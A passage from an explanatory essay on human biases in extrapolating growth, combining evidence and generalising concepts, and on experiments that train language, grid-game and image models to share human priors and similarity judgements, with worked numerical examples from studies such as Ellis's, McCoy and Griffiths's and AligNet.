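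In the 1970s, Willem Wagenaar and his colleagues described this bias with a formula. If a series multiplies by e^b at each step, people continue it as if it multiplied by αe^(βb), where β is the share of the growth rate that they take into account and α reflects a general willingness to give large numbers. Timmers and Wagenaar reported in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* that β was about 0.20 for most people who saw numbers and 0.04 for most who saw graphs. For example, the series 3, 7, 20, 55, 148 multiplies by about 2.7 a year, so it should reach 22,026 five years later. If α is 1, someone whose β is 0.20 would predict about 400, and someone whose β is 0.04 would predict about 180.

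Wagenaar and Timmers, in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, showed 128 psychology students three, five or seven points from the same stretch of an exponential curve. Predictions were worse with more points, and those made from three points were about three times as high as those made from seven. The proposed explanation is that people judge growth by the differences between neighbouring numbers, which are smaller when the points are closer together.

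This result counts against the psychologist Gregory Jones's theory that people fit the simplest polynomial through the points. For the series from 3 to 148, such a polynomial would predict 737 from three points and 4,035 from seven, so more points should have helped. But Jones argued in *Perception of inflation* (1984) that a polynomial explained another researcher's inflation data better than Wagenaar's kind of formula did. Correcting people's answers by reversing the bias would require knowing which account is right, because the two imply different corrections.

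### Whether expecting growth to slow is a mistake

Rational analysis, an approach in psychology, asks what behaviour would work best in people's actual environment before calling any of it an error. Its defenders can point out that exponential growth rarely lasts. Schonger and Sele (2021) acknowledge in *Intuition and exponential growth* that most or all of the processes in question eventually reach a limit, so a logistic curve, which starts out exponential and then levels off, may be a better model of the long run. If the quantity that doubled from 0.5 to 1 has a ceiling of 10, a logistic curve through those two points reaches about 9 after six more steps. The straight-line answer of 4 is then too low, but the exponential answer of 64 is much further off.

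This is a good defence of someone who has to continue a graph without knowing what produced it, but it works less well for the Swiss students, because their question fixed the growth rate. If they had assumed that the epidemic would slow down, those asked how long it would take to reach a million cases should have said more than 30 days, but their median answer was exactly 30, the correct answer. They weren't all just guessing "a month" either, since at the slower growth rate, where the right answer was 80 days, the medians were 80 and 90. So most of the error probably comes from the difficulty of working out a very large number, not from a belief about epidemics.

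A human prior should include the reasonable belief that growth tends to level off, but not people's failure to work out what a stated growth rate implies. Imitative generalisation could easily pick up both. If people predicting from the background material Z underestimate growth, the search might settle on a Z that describes growth in doubling times, which would be harmless. It might also settle on one that exaggerates the growth rate to offset their bias, which could fit the training data well and then fail on new cases that require predictions further ahead.

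### Straight lines and moving objects

Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) asked 521 people to extend trends in scatterplots. The answers were precise and nearly unbiased for linear trends but consistently too low for noisy exponential ones, whether people pointed to a position on the graph or named a number. In other work, chains of learners ended with a rising straight line whatever curve they started from, which suggests that people also expect straight lines before seeing much data.

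In an experiment in *Misunderstanding Savings Growth* (2011), most participants expected savings to grow in a straight line over 40 years. At 7 per cent interest, $1,000 would grow to about $15,000 in that time, but someone who assumed it would earn the same $70 in interest every year would expect $3,800.

In a related error, people tend to assume that an accumulating total follows the same shape as the flow into it. In *Reducing the Linear Perception of Nonlinearity*, Dutt and Gonzalez (2011) call this relying on a correlation heuristic. If emissions levelled off, the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would keep rising for as long as more went in than came out, but someone using this heuristic would expect it to level off too.

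Over short distances, a straight line is a good approximation to almost any smooth curve. If a quantity grows by 1 per cent a step, the line through the last two points is only about 0.2 per cent too low after six steps, but if the quantity doubles each step, the line is too low by a factor of 16. Much of what people track, such as a child's height or the price of bread, usually changes slowly enough for a straight line to predict it well. The Swiss results fit this pattern. Among students who saw growth rates and estimated cases, 65 per cent underestimated growth of 9 per cent a day, and 90 per cent underestimated growth of 26 per cent a day. Extrapolating in a straight line is therefore likely to do most harm where change is unusually fast.

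People sometimes expect a moving object to curve when it will go straight. Around 1980, the psychologist Michael McCloskey and his colleagues asked American students to draw the path of a ball after it leaves a curved tube lying flat on a table. The ball goes straight, but many students drew it continuing to curve. Later experiments found that people did better when they watched animations of the possible paths than when they worked from a still diagram. A developer who asked people for drawings could therefore collect less accurate judgements than the same people would make when watching objects move.

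Some apparent errors about physics may also be sensible responses to poor information. Adam Sanborn, Vikash Mansinghka and Thomas Griffiths showed in 2013 that people who used the correct laws but could not see speeds precisely would be expected to make several known mistakes about which of two colliding objects is heavier. This explanation doesn't obviously extend to the belief that the ball keeps turning. In any case, the path of a ball is a matter of fact, and a model can learn it from video without human judgements.

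### Combining a prior with evidence

Someone with a good prior and good evidence may still combine them badly. In base-rate neglect, people give the prior too little weight, and in conservatism they give too little to the new evidence. Suppose nine bags in ten contain 70 per cent blue chips and the tenth contains 70 per cent red. Someone draws four red chips and one blue from a bag, putting each chip back before the next draw, and has to judge how likely the bag is to be mostly red.

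Howe and colleagues describe both errors with two numbers. A weight β mixes the person's stated prior with a flat one, so that at β = 0 the stated prior has no influence. A second weight, γ, says how many chips each observed chip counts for. Applied to the invented bag, their model gives these answers:

| How the person reasons | β | γ | Probability that the bag is mostly red |
|---|---|---|---|
| As Bayes' rule requires | 1 | 1 | 59% |
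| Ignores the prior | 0 | 1 | 93% |
| Counts each chip as half a chip | 1 | 0.5 | 28% |
| Does both | 0 | 0.5 | 78% |

The two errors have opposite effects here, so someone who makes both gets closer to the right answer than someone who makes only one. You often can't tell from the final estimate alone which error produced it. Howe and colleagues could separate the errors because they had each participant's histograms. They found no apparent relationship between the two errors within individuals, so applying the same correction to everyone would improve some people's answers and make others' worse.

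Some apparent neglect of base rates may be reasonable distrust. Experimenters have often assumed that participants accept whatever base rate they are told, but participants who doubt the figure should give it less weight.

Imitative generalisation avoids part of this problem, because people judge the plausibility of Z and the likely answers separately, and the formula combines them. A model trained directly on people's final extrapolations would also learn the mistakes they make in combining the two. But the problem remains when Z itself contains base rates. Suppose Z includes the claim that only one dog in a hundred in some region is a malamute. A labeller who sees a wolf-like dog from there still has to combine that base rate with the dog's appearance.

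### What people assume about how the examples were chosen

Conservatism makes more sense when observations are not independent. In *Sampling Assumptions in Inductive Generalization*, Navarro, Dry and Lee imagine someone learning how strong beer is. The first four beers this person comes across have an alcohol content of 4.5 or 4.6 per cent. If they were independent draws from all the world's beers, they would be strong evidence that beer is always between 4 and 5 per cent. But two are the same brand and all four are Australian, so it is wiser to count them as one or two observations. Someone who did this would be less surprised by a Belgian beer at 8.5 per cent.

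This puts the learner somewhere between strong sampling, where the examples come from the category itself, and weak sampling, where they turn up for unrelated reasons. Navarro and colleagues call the probability that any one example is strongly sampled θ. An example that fits rule h then has the probability

(1 − θ)/|X| + θ/|h|,

where |X| is the number of possible items and |h| is the number that the rule allows. In the number game with 16, 8, 2 and 64, the evidence favours "powers of two" over "even numbers" by about 4,800 to 1 when θ is 1, by 1,200 to 1 when θ is 0.5, by 30 to 1 when θ is 0.1, and not at all when θ is 0. In two experiments by Navarro and colleagues, most people generalised as if they assumed some mixture, but the mixture differed greatly from person to person.

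Ransom, Hendrickson and colleagues (2018), in *Representational and sampling assumptions drive individual differences in single category generalisation*, tested whether a cover story could change this assumption. Participants saw rectangles with a short black line somewhere along the bottom edge and learned that these were "Wuggams". After four examples, some saw eight more that a "helpful teacher" had supposedly picked to show the full range. Others chose boxes to open and found Wuggams inside. Both groups saw the same twelve examples and then judged 19 rectangles with the line in various places.

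In the first experiment, with 603 people, the story about how the examples were chosen made almost no difference. People who saw twelve examples accepted a narrower range than people who saw four, even if they had opened the boxes themselves. In the second experiment, with 404 people, Ransom and colleagues told the box-openers that some boxes would be stuck, so those boxes might have held something else. This time people narrowed the category when the examples came from the helpful teacher, but not when they came from the boxes. Ransom and colleagues think the new wording made people believe that the examples in the boxes were random.

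An AI company's raters could make the same mistake. Training examples are often whatever someone could collect, but a rater who sees a dozen of them neatly laid out may assume that someone chose them to show where the category ends. The rater would then define the category too narrowly, and the first experiment suggests that a brief note saying the examples are random might not prevent this.

People interpreted the word "Wuggam" in different ways. Some accepted any line within a certain range, others accepted any line on one side of a boundary, and a few accepted every rectangle with a line in it. None of these readings is a mistake, because people saw only positive examples. But how the examples were chosen is a matter of fact, and someone with a false belief about it will misjudge what the person using the word meant. The remedy is to correct that belief without overruling people's sense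 of the word.

### Remedies

The most effective remedies have changed the question. Giving the Swiss students doubling times instead of growth rates made their median estimate seventeen times as high, though still only a quarter of the correct figure, and asking for a length of time removed the error from the median. Timmers and Wagenaar got a large improvement by restating rising series as falling ones. For example, a rising petrol price can be restated as the falling amount of petrol a dollar buys. Of 35 students who worked with falling series, those who predicted a value five years ahead had a median β of between 0.54 and 0.65, compared with about 0.20 for rising series, and the best quarter of them were about right. The improvement was smaller for graphs.

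Logarithmic scales, on which each equal step up the axis multiplies the quantity, turn exponential growth into a straight line. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, 122 people made predictions from 20 figures each, and their estimates were closer to the target on logarithmic scales than on ordinary ones. *Is my visualization better than yours?* found that people misread the small marks on a logarithmic axis and overestimated future growth on one question. On an ordinary scale, they read existing data with about 90 per cent accuracy, but around 40 per cent gave the wrong answer when comparing how two curves would grow. A developer might therefore show raters an ordinary scale for describing data and a logarithmic one for predicting.

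Explaining the bias helps less reliably. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* describes an experiment in which researchers told some Americans that many people forget how the spread speeds up, and that cases were doubling every three days. This changed the shape of their estimates of case numbers for the week of 17 to 23 March 2020. Schonger and Sele call the evidence on teaching mixed, with a partial benefit in some studies and almost none in others. In their own sample, students who knew about the bias still badly underestimated growth.

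*Misperception of Exponential Growth* (Cordes, Foltice and Langer, 2019) distinguishes arithmetic problems from conceptual ones, such as not understanding how exponential growth works. A calculator helps only with the arithmetic. The amount participants would pay for arithmetic help had little to do with how much it would have benefited them, so raters who have a calculator might not use it when they most need it.

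Averaging over people removes errors that point in different directions, but it would not have helped here because 15,000 was already the median of 115 students' answers. Selecting the right people looks more promising. The students in Timmers and Wagenaar's experiment tended to keep their rank from one set of problems to another, so a developer could test raters on problems with known answers and rely on those who do well. This would work only for factual questions, because questions of meaning have no known answers to test against, and a panel selected for mathematical skill might extend "tidy" or "fair" differently from everyone else.

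Wagenaar and Timmers allowed people 20 seconds a problem, and Schonger and Sele asked students not to use calculators. A company's raters could spend an hour on a page of assumptions and check the sums in a spreadsheet, so these studies probably exaggerate how badly raters would handle a growth rate stated on the page. But every problem in these experiments was about one quantity, and most made it obvious that the quantity was growing. A rater may not notice that an assumption buried in a long argument compounds, and would then have no reason to check the sums.

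## Experiments that train models on human priors over rules and concepts

Once researchers know roughly which rules people find natural, they can try to make a model favour the same ones. Three projects from 2022 and 2023 did this on small tasks. Kevin Ellis fitted a prior over written rules to people's answers. Sreejan Kumar and colleagues trained agents to predict people's descriptions of patterns. Thomas McCoy and Thomas Griffiths trained a network on thousands of problems drawn from a prior that scientists had specified.

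Such training can make a model's answers more like people's, mistakes included, and it can also make more of them right. These two effects are easy to confuse, but they go together only where people are right. Small artificial tasks help to separate them, because the experimenter usually wrote the rule and knows the right answer. These tasks also let researchers train networks that differ in only one respect, which shows what caused a difference in generalisation. They can't show how large the effect would be in a commercial language model, which has already learned from a vast amount of human writing before anyone tries to give it a human prior.

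### Fitting a prior over written rules

Ellis (2023), in *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language*, built a learner that states its guesses in English. In the number game, a language model looks at the example numbers and proposes up to 100 rules, such as "the number is a power of 2". A language model then translates each rule into a short computer program, which shows which numbers from 1 to 100 the rule includes. The prediction for a new number x is a weighted vote among the proposed rules C:

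P(x belongs | examples) ≈ Σ w(C) × [x is in C]

The bracket equals 1 if the rule includes x and 0 if it doesn't. Each weight w(C) is the rule's posterior probability, calculated as if the proposed rules were the only ones. Tenenbaum's original model of the game had to evaluate over 5,000 rules.

To get the prior P(C) from people, Ellis used an existing network that turns any sentence into 384 numbers, φ(C), which are similar for sentences with similar meanings. The prior is then

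P(C) ∝ exp(θ · φ(C)),

and training adjusts θ until the predictions match people's answers as closely as possible. Nobody has to rate the rules themselves.

Suppose the only example is 16 and the language model suggests three rules, invented here for illustration: "powers of two", "even numbers" and "square numbers", which have 6, 50 and 10 members. If all three have the same prior, the probability that 32 belongs is 65 per cent. If 79 per cent of people accept 32, training can match that figure by halving the prior of "square numbers". Since θ works on the meaning of the sentence, this would also lower the prior of "perfect squares", even for examples that no participant has seen.

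Ellis compared the fitted prior with one taken directly from a language model, using the probability the model assigned to each sentence. The language model's own prior already matched the average ratings of eight people fairly well, and the fitted prior matched them very closely. Stating the rules in Python instead of English made the match much worse. When asked directly, GPT-4 gave answers quite unlike people's, though Ellis points out that they weren't wrong, because nothing determines whether 30 belongs with 60. Bazigaran and Sohn (2025), in *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, later found that OpenAI's o1-mini barely generalised from a single number, whereas people generalised both to nearby numbers and to numbers that fit rules such as "multiples of 5". GPT-4 and o1-mini are both old models now.

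His second task had right answers. It used data from an earlier study in which 1,596 people learned 112 concepts from batches of up to five shapes that varied in size, colour and form. After each batch, they found out which shapes belonged to the concept. With a tuned prior and 100 proposals per batch, the model accounted for 81 per cent of the variation in people's answers, and its accuracy was within 3 per cent of theirs. Tuning mattered much more here than for numbers, because the same logical rule can be worded in many ways and the untuned prior was highly sensitive to wording.

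Fitting the prior to people therefore made the model more accurate as well as more like people. But when Ellis tuned the model for accuracy alone, it slightly outperformed people and resembled them less. For example, under one concept a shape belonged if it was the largest in its batch and also blue, but people seem to have learned "the largest blue shape", and so did the model fitted to them. If the largest shape in a batch is yellow, nothing belongs under the true rule, but people would choose the largest blue one.

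The 81 per cent figure comes from new participants and new examples, but the same 112 concepts. Ellis also tested two new concepts, "shapes with the majority colour" and "shapes with the least common colour", on 16 people. Using its existing prior, the model correctly predicted that people would learn the first after two batches. It predicted four batches for the second, but people needed three. This is encouraging evidence that the prior carries over to new rules, though it comes from very few people.

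### Grid patterns and how people describe them

Ellis's prior is part of a formula outside the language model, but Kumar, Correa and colleagues (2022), in *Using natural language and program abstractions to instill human inductive biases*, tried to change how a network itself generalises. They first collected patterns that people find natural, using four-by-four boards in which each tile was red or white. A participant saw a board with one tile covered and guessed its colour, on the understanding that a very simple rule had produced the board. The next participant saw the completed board with a different tile covered, and so on.

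This method, Gibbs sampling with people, uses the same mathematics as iterated learning. If people expect the tiles on a two-tile board to match 80 per cent of the time, someone who sees one red tile will guess with probability 0.8 that the covered one is red. From the first guess onwards, 80 per cent of boards will therefore match, as people expect. Like iterated learning, the method works only if people guess in proportion to their beliefs.

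Kumar and colleagues kept the 500 boards that people produced most often. To create control boards that had similar statistics but were not made by people, they trained a small network to fill in covered tiles on people's boards, which it did with over 99 per cent accuracy. The network then replaced the participants in the procedure, starting from random boards.

Reinforcement-learning agents played a game on the boards. At the start, only one red tile is visible, and the agent has to uncover the other red tiles while uncovering as few white tiles as possible. People did better on the boards that came from people than on the machine-made ones, but an agent did better on the machine-made boards even though it was trained on people's boards.

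Kumar and colleagues then trained agents to also predict a numerical summary of the hidden board while playing. The summary came from one of several sources: descriptions that people had to write so that someone else could reproduce the board, a computer-written list of the red tiles' positions, or programs that drew the board by moving a pen. In one version, the system that wrote these programs could save a sequence of moves it often used, such as one that draws a U, and reuse it as a single command.

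| What the agent also had to predict | Boards on which it did better |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Machine-made |
| The board itself | No significant difference |
| A list of positions | Machine-made |
| People's descriptions | People's |
| Programs without saved commands | No significant difference |
| Programs with saved commands | People's |

Kumar and colleagues think abstraction explains the pattern. People use concepts such as "U shape" to shorten their descriptions, and saved commands shorten programs in the same way. Boards that people described briefly also tended to have short programs, but only when the system could save commands.

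The agent trained on people's descriptions did better than the agent with no additional task on people's boards, where human expectations had shaped the patterns, but worse on machine-made ones. A developer who needed an agent for machine-made boards would have done better without the human prior from the descriptions.

The agents learned from only 500 boards, each with 9 to 12 descriptions. A four-by-four board like these has 65,536 possible patterns, while an eight-by-eight board has about 18 quintillion. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that collecting enough descriptions could become too expensive for larger environments. They suggest fine-tuning a model on people's descriptions to generate more, which would again require checking how well a model can substitute for people.

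### Distilling a prior into a network

In *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, McCoy and Griffiths (2023) used a prior much like one Yang and Piantadosi had proposed for how people learn language, and collected no human judgements. The prior covers formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow an abstract rule, such as AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on. It builds rules from a few basic operations and gives more probability to rules that need fewer of them.

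McCoy and Griffiths wanted to transfer this prior to the starting weights of a neural network. They call the method inductive bias distillation, and it repeats four steps:

1. Draw a language from the prior, and draw two sets of strings from that language.
2. Copy the network and train the copy on the first set.
3. Test the copy on the second set.
4. Adjust the original network's weights so that a new copy, trained in the same way, would make fewer errors.

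After many rounds, the network's starting weights let it learn new languages quickly. On 56 languages it hadn't been trained on, it needed about as few examples as Yang and Piantadosi's Bayesian program. An ordinary network of the same design needed about ten times as many. The distilled network took at most two and a half minutes to learn a language, while the Bayesian program took up to seven days. *Distilling Symbolic Priors for Concept Learning into Neural Networks* (Marinescu, McCoy and Griffiths, 2024) applied the approach to learning concepts from a few examples.

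Later work has questioned whether a prior produced these gains in performance. In *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025) reasoned that a network that had absorbed its training distribution as a prior should fail badly on other languages if it had trained on only one. Instead, they found that training on one language could help as much as training on 5,000, provided that the language required a useful skill such as counting. Training that favoured more complex languages worked as well as training that favoured simple ones. The benefit disappeared in a type of network that can't count. Goodale and colleagues conclude that the network acquires tools, such as a counter, rather than a preference for simplicity.

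Tarshish and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"*, tested one of the published networks on longer strings. Each string in the language was n As followed by n Bs. After 1,000 training strings, in which n was never more than 16, the network had a perfect score on McCoy and Griffiths's measure, which considers only the 25 most frequent strings. But it correctly predicted where a string should end only up to n = 38, and beyond that it predicted the end too early. With 100,000 training strings, the limit rose to n = 45. The Bayesian program had found the rule, which works for any n.

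McCoy and Griffiths also trained the network on each new language for only 6 to 15 passes through the data. When Well and colleagues trained it for longer, its predictions on new strings got worse, most clearly for languages with a large variety of strings. A Bayesian learner's prior would normally prevent this decline. So even if a developer draws training tasks from an accurate human prior, the network may not adopt that prior, and testing only on common cases would not reveal the failure.

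### From invented languages to English

McCoy and Griffiths also trained their networks on real speech rather than artificial tasks, using 8.5 million words that English-speaking parents had said to their children. The table compares ordinary and distilled networks by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, so lower is better.

| Units in each hidden layer | Share of the English text | Ordinary network | Distilled network |
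|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | One thirty-second | 57.4 | 51.2 |
| 1,024 | Half | 23.4 | 22.7 |
| 1,024 | All | 19.75 | 19.67 |

The improvement falls from about 11 per cent in the first row to 0.4 per cent in the last. This makes sense because a prior matters less when there is plenty of data and the test resembles it. But distillation also did little for large networks trained on very little English. McCoy and Griffiths suggest that these networks needed more text to adapt what they had learned from the invented languages.

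Average perplexity can also hide differences on rare sentences. When the network was trained on all the text, distillation made little difference to average perplexity, but the distilled network was usually better at handling deeply nested phrases, such as "the book on the chair in the room by the kitchen is blue". The invented languages had included a lot of this kind of repetition.

If the same holds for large language models, a human prior would make little difference on ordinary text but more on unusual inputs or after fine-tuning on a small dataset. This is an extrapolation from small LSTMs, an older type of neural network. McCoy and Griffiths found that distillation worked less well in transformers, the type today's language models use.

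### Adding people's answers to a distilled prior

Distillation gives a network a prior that scientists attribute to people, perhaps wrongly. In *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models*, Lake, Jagadish and Jiang (2026) therefore fine-tuned a transformer on people's answers after first training it to imitate a Bayesian model.

For the number game, the first stage used 100,000 artificial problems and the second used people's answers to 178 sets of example numbers. Lake and colleagues then compared several models with people's answers on 51 other sets. The "typical error" in the table is the root-mean-square difference between the model's probability of a yes answer and the share of people who answered yes.

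| Model | Correlation with people | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian model | 0.66 | 0.302 |
| Bayesian model, prior refitted to people | 0.67 | 0.301 |
| Bayesian model, prior and likelihood refitted | 0.78 | 0.166 |
| Network, distillation only | 0.65 | 0.307 |
| Network, people's answers only | 0.54 | 0.221 |
| Network, both stages | 0.81 | 0.153 |

The two-stage network also predicted people's answers best in the three other kinds of task that Lake and colleagues tried. Giving each of the model's 5,084 rules its own adjustable prior hardly helped (second row), which is more surprising. Most of the improvement came when the likelihood could change too. This suggests that people differed from the model mainly in how they connected rules with numbers, and less in which rules they found plausible beforehand. Imitative generalisation would at least collect both kinds of judgement.

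Ellis had found a much larger benefit from tuning a prior on the same game, but the two tests aren't equivalent. Lake and colleagues withheld whole sets, while Ellis withheld individual judgements, so his model could train on other answers about the same example numbers. He also fitted a curve to convert the model's probabilities into people's ratings, which would have improved the match between them.

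All these scores measure how closely a model matches people. Given 66 and 78, the original Bayesian model assigned "multiples of 6" a probability of 0.53, but people mostly missed that rule or found it unconvincing. If a program were generating multiples of 6, the model that matched people better would predict the program's output less accurately.

### Language models that state and revise rules

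More recent work also has a language model write the rules, as Ellis did. In *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models* (2025), a system reads a description of a situation and writes a small probabilistic model of it. The inferences from these models generally matched people's judgements about as closely as the judgements of one half of the participants matched those of the other half.

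*Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that gives each rule both an English description and a Python program. The system keeps a small collection of candidate rules. When a new example arrives, a language model proposes revisions to them, and the system scores the rules by prior and likelihood, drops weak ones and duplicates strong ones. The prior favours short descriptions, and in the number game each additional word divides a rule's prior by about 2.7. Piriyakulkij and colleagues didn't fit this prior to human data.

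This was enough to match people well on several tasks. One used 250 rules for turning one list of numbers into another. With only five proposals at a time, the system was far better than an earlier program, which searched through up to 500,000, at predicting which rules people would find hard. Much of the human prior may therefore have come from the language model, which generates rules based on what it learned from human writing. The experiments mainly used GPT-4, so they don't show how current models would perform.

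The system also reproduced the effect of example order on people's conclusions. People who see 30, 31 and 33 first tend to settle on "numbers around 30", and they keep that rule even when 24, 21, 36 and 39 follow. If 31 comes near the end of the same seven numbers, they settle on multiples of three and disregard the 31. A learner that weighed all the examples together would reach the same conclusion in both orders. The effect was stronger in people who had to memorise other numbers at the same time. Piriyakulkij and colleagues reproduced the stronger effect by reducing the number of candidate rules from 70 to 20.

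They also tested the system as a shopping assistant, where the aim was to perform well. It chose questions that would best narrow down what a customer wanted, and it found the preferred product more often than a language model with ordinary prompts did. The test used an artificial list of products and did not compare the system's way of asking questions with people's.

Piriyakulkij and colleagues tested a computer system on Zendo, a game in which players build arrangements of coloured shapes to discover a hidden rule. More computing power at first made the system's answers more like people's, but beyond a certain point it made them less so. The researchers attribute this to the limited number of possibilities that people can consider. A developer who wants a model to apply a word to new cases as people do might therefore have to limit its search, even though a longer search could be better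 at finding rules that people tend to miss.

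## Experiments that train image models on human similarity judgements

Researchers can test more directly whether human judgements improve generalisation by using photographs than by using grid patterns or invented languages. They can take a network that already recognises objects, train it further on people's judgements of which things are alike, and compare its accuracy on new photographs before and after. This comparison doesn't show that the judgements caused any change in accuracy, because the further training usually adds other things too, such as more images or guidance from a stronger model.

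These experiments try to increase representational alignment, the degree to which a model treats as similar the things that people treat as similar.

### Odd-one-out judgements

In the odd-one-out task, a person sees three pictures and picks the one least like the other two. The answer is obvious for a cat, a dog and a candelabra, but people can reasonably disagree about a knife, a table and a candelabra. Unlike a rating scale, the task doesn't require everyone to mean the same thing by "seven out of ten".

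The largest collection of these judgements uses THINGS, a set of photographs of 1,854 everyday objects. The psychologist Martin Hebart and his colleagues had gathered 1.46 million choices from 5,301 online workers by 2020, and the collection later grew to 4.7 million choices from 12,340 people. Random guessing would match a third of the choices, and because people disagree with one another, even the best possible predictor would match only about two thirds.

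A network can do the odd-one-out task without being trained for it. The network converts each picture into a representation, a list of several hundred numbers. To measure how similar two pictures are, researchers multiply the two lists number by number and add up the products, sometimes after scaling the lists to the same overall magnitude. The picture left out of the most similar pair is the network's odd one out.

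The similarities also give probabilities. Suppose a network's similarity is 2 for the cat and the dog, 0.5 for the cat and the candelabra, and 0.3 for the dog and the candelabra. The probability that it picks the candelabra as the odd one out is then

e^2 / (e^2 + e^0.5 + e^0.3) = 0.71.

### Larger classifiers were not consistently closer to people

Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022), in *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations*, compared the choices of many image models with the human choices in THINGS. A model's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of over a million labelled photographs, was almost uncorrelated with how well it agreed with people (a correlation of 0.099). Making an ImageNet classifier larger improved its accuracy but did not consistently bring it closer to human judgements. Agreement depended much more on the training data and objective than on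 size or architecture. Models trained on images paired with text, or on larger and more varied collections, agreed with people better.

The researchers then kept each network fixed and multiplied its representations by a matrix W, which they chose to maximise the probability of people's choices. This substantially improved agreement with people on objects not used to fit W. It also improved agreement on two other datasets, for which people had arranged pictures on a screen so that similar ones were close together. A matrix can only reweight and combine the numbers a network already produces, so the networks must have contained much of the information people use, but given it the wrong weight. The networks represented food and animals well, but objects related to sport or royalty poorly.

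### gLocal and the loss of fine distinctions

A transformation that improves agreement with people can make a network worse at other tasks. THINGS has only one picture of each object, so people never have to tell a husky from a malamute, and training on their choices doesn't reward a network for keeping the two apart. Suppose a representation has one number for how animal-like a picture is and another for the shape of the snout, with a husky at (3, 1) and a malamute at (3, −1). If a transformation multiplies the second number by zero, the network can still pick the table as the odd one out from a dog, a cat and a table, but both breeds become (3, 0). The 2022 method would tend to encourage this because it penalised large entries in W, and the penalty is smaller when W discards information the triplets don't need.

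gLocal, a method published in 2023, fits people's choices and is designed to preserve each picture's nearest neighbours. Pictures of huskies should stay close together while whole groups, such as animals and furniture, move further apart. *Human-Aligned Image Models Improve Visual Decoding from the Brain* (Rajabi, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports that naive transformations made networks worse at other tasks, whereas gLocal maintained or slightly improved their performance.

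gLocal also helped when combined with Tip-Adapter, a method for learning new classes from a few labelled examples. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, the combination improved on Tip-Adapter alone by 6 to 19 per cent, depending on the model. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) report these figures in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, a preprint that introduces a more ambitious method, AligNet.

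### How AligNet works

AligNet changes the network's weights instead of transforming its output. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) published the peer-reviewed version in *Nature* under the same title.

Fine-tuning a network directly on the THINGS choices nearly always made it worse than the original at learning ImageNet classes from one example each. The fine-tuned network also matched people's choices in THINGS less well than a network trained with AligNet did, probably because it overfitted to so few pictures. AligNet therefore uses people's choices to produce a much larger training set, in three steps.

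1. **Fit a teacher to people.** The teacher is SigLIP-So400m, a large model that learned from images paired with text. The researchers fit a transformation of its representations, x′ = Wx + b, to the choices in THINGS. A penalty discourages W from doing anything except multiplying all the numbers by the same amount, which helps to preserve fine distinctions. The transformation raises the teacher's agreement with people from 44.2 to 61.7 per cent.
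2. **Label new triplets.** The teacher sorts ImageNet's 1.28 million training photographs into 500 clusters. The researchers draw ten million triplets, each with two photographs from one cluster and one from another, and the teacher gives the probability that each picture is the odd one out.
3. **Fine-tune other models.** Each "student" model adjusts its weights so that its probabilities move closer to the teacher's. Another penalty keeps the weights close to their starting values.

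The third step measures the gap between the teacher's probabilities p and the student's probabilities q with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

Σ p × log(p / q)

Suppose the teacher gives the three possible answers probabilities of 0.71, 0.16 and 0.13, and the student gives them 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. If training moves the student to 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the gap falls from about 0.20 to 0.03. The student learns how confident to be as well as which answer to give. The teacher's confidence comes from a statistical model of how divided people would be over each triplet, so AligNet keeps some of the disagreement that a single majority answer would hide.

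People don't judge the ten million triplets themselves, so the method depends on the teacher model correctly extending their choices from 1,854 pictures to more than a million. To check this, Muttenthaler and colleagues collected new judgements of ImageNet triplets from 473 people. When the three pictures came from broadly different categories, an ordinary classifier agreed with the majority answer 36 per cent of the time before AligNet training and 68 per cent afterwards. The other student models scored between 66 and 69 per cent after training. An individual participant agreed with the majority of the others 62 per cent of the time, so the trained models predicted the majority answer better than a typical person did. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 language model that also accepts images, scored 61 per cent without AligNet training.

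Agreement improved less when all three pictures came from the same category, and one student, DINOv1, didn't improve at all. On an older set of similarity ratings, AligNet helped within animals and cars but made no apparent difference for fruit, furniture or vegetables. The researchers suspect this is because THINGS contains more animals and vehicles. A human prior may be less useful in areas where people have made few judgements.

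Participants received £7.70 for 330 judgements, plus a bonus of £0.77. At that rate, 4.7 million judgements would cost about £110,000 to £120,000. The researchers kept most of the improvement on other tasks when they used a hundredth as many machine-labelled triplets, but this doesn't show how many human judgements the teacher model needs.

### Accuracy on new images

To test whether the new representations were more useful, the researchers froze each network and trained a simple classifier on top of it. They compared students that had originally learned in different ways:

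- The ViT models are ordinary classifiers, which learned from ImageNet labels.
- CapPa learned to write captions.
- DINOv1 and DINOv2 learned from images without labels.
- SigLIP learned from images paired with text.

| Test | What the model has to do | Change after AligNet |
|---|---|---|
| One-shot classification | Learn each class from one labelled picture | Better in 32 of 40 cases |
| BREEDS | Recognise new kinds of a familiar category | Better for every model on all four tests |
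| ImageNet-A | Classify natural photographs that often fool models | Better for every main model type, by up to 9.5 percentage points |
| ImageNet-C | Classify blurred, noisy or otherwise corrupted pictures | 1.8 points better on average, but SigLIP slightly worse |
| ImageNet-R | Classify drawings, sculptures and similar renditions | 1.4 points better on average, but SigLIP slightly worse |

In one-shot classification, the 40 cases covered ten datasets, including flowers, birds, scenes and types of land seen from above. DINOv2 had one of the largest gains. Its accuracy on a dataset of cat and dog breeds rose to 2.7 times its previous level. Among the ordinary classifiers, larger networks benefited more. With ten labelled examples per class, average accuracy rose by 2.4 percentage points for the smallest network, 6.3 for the middle one and 8.3 for the largest.

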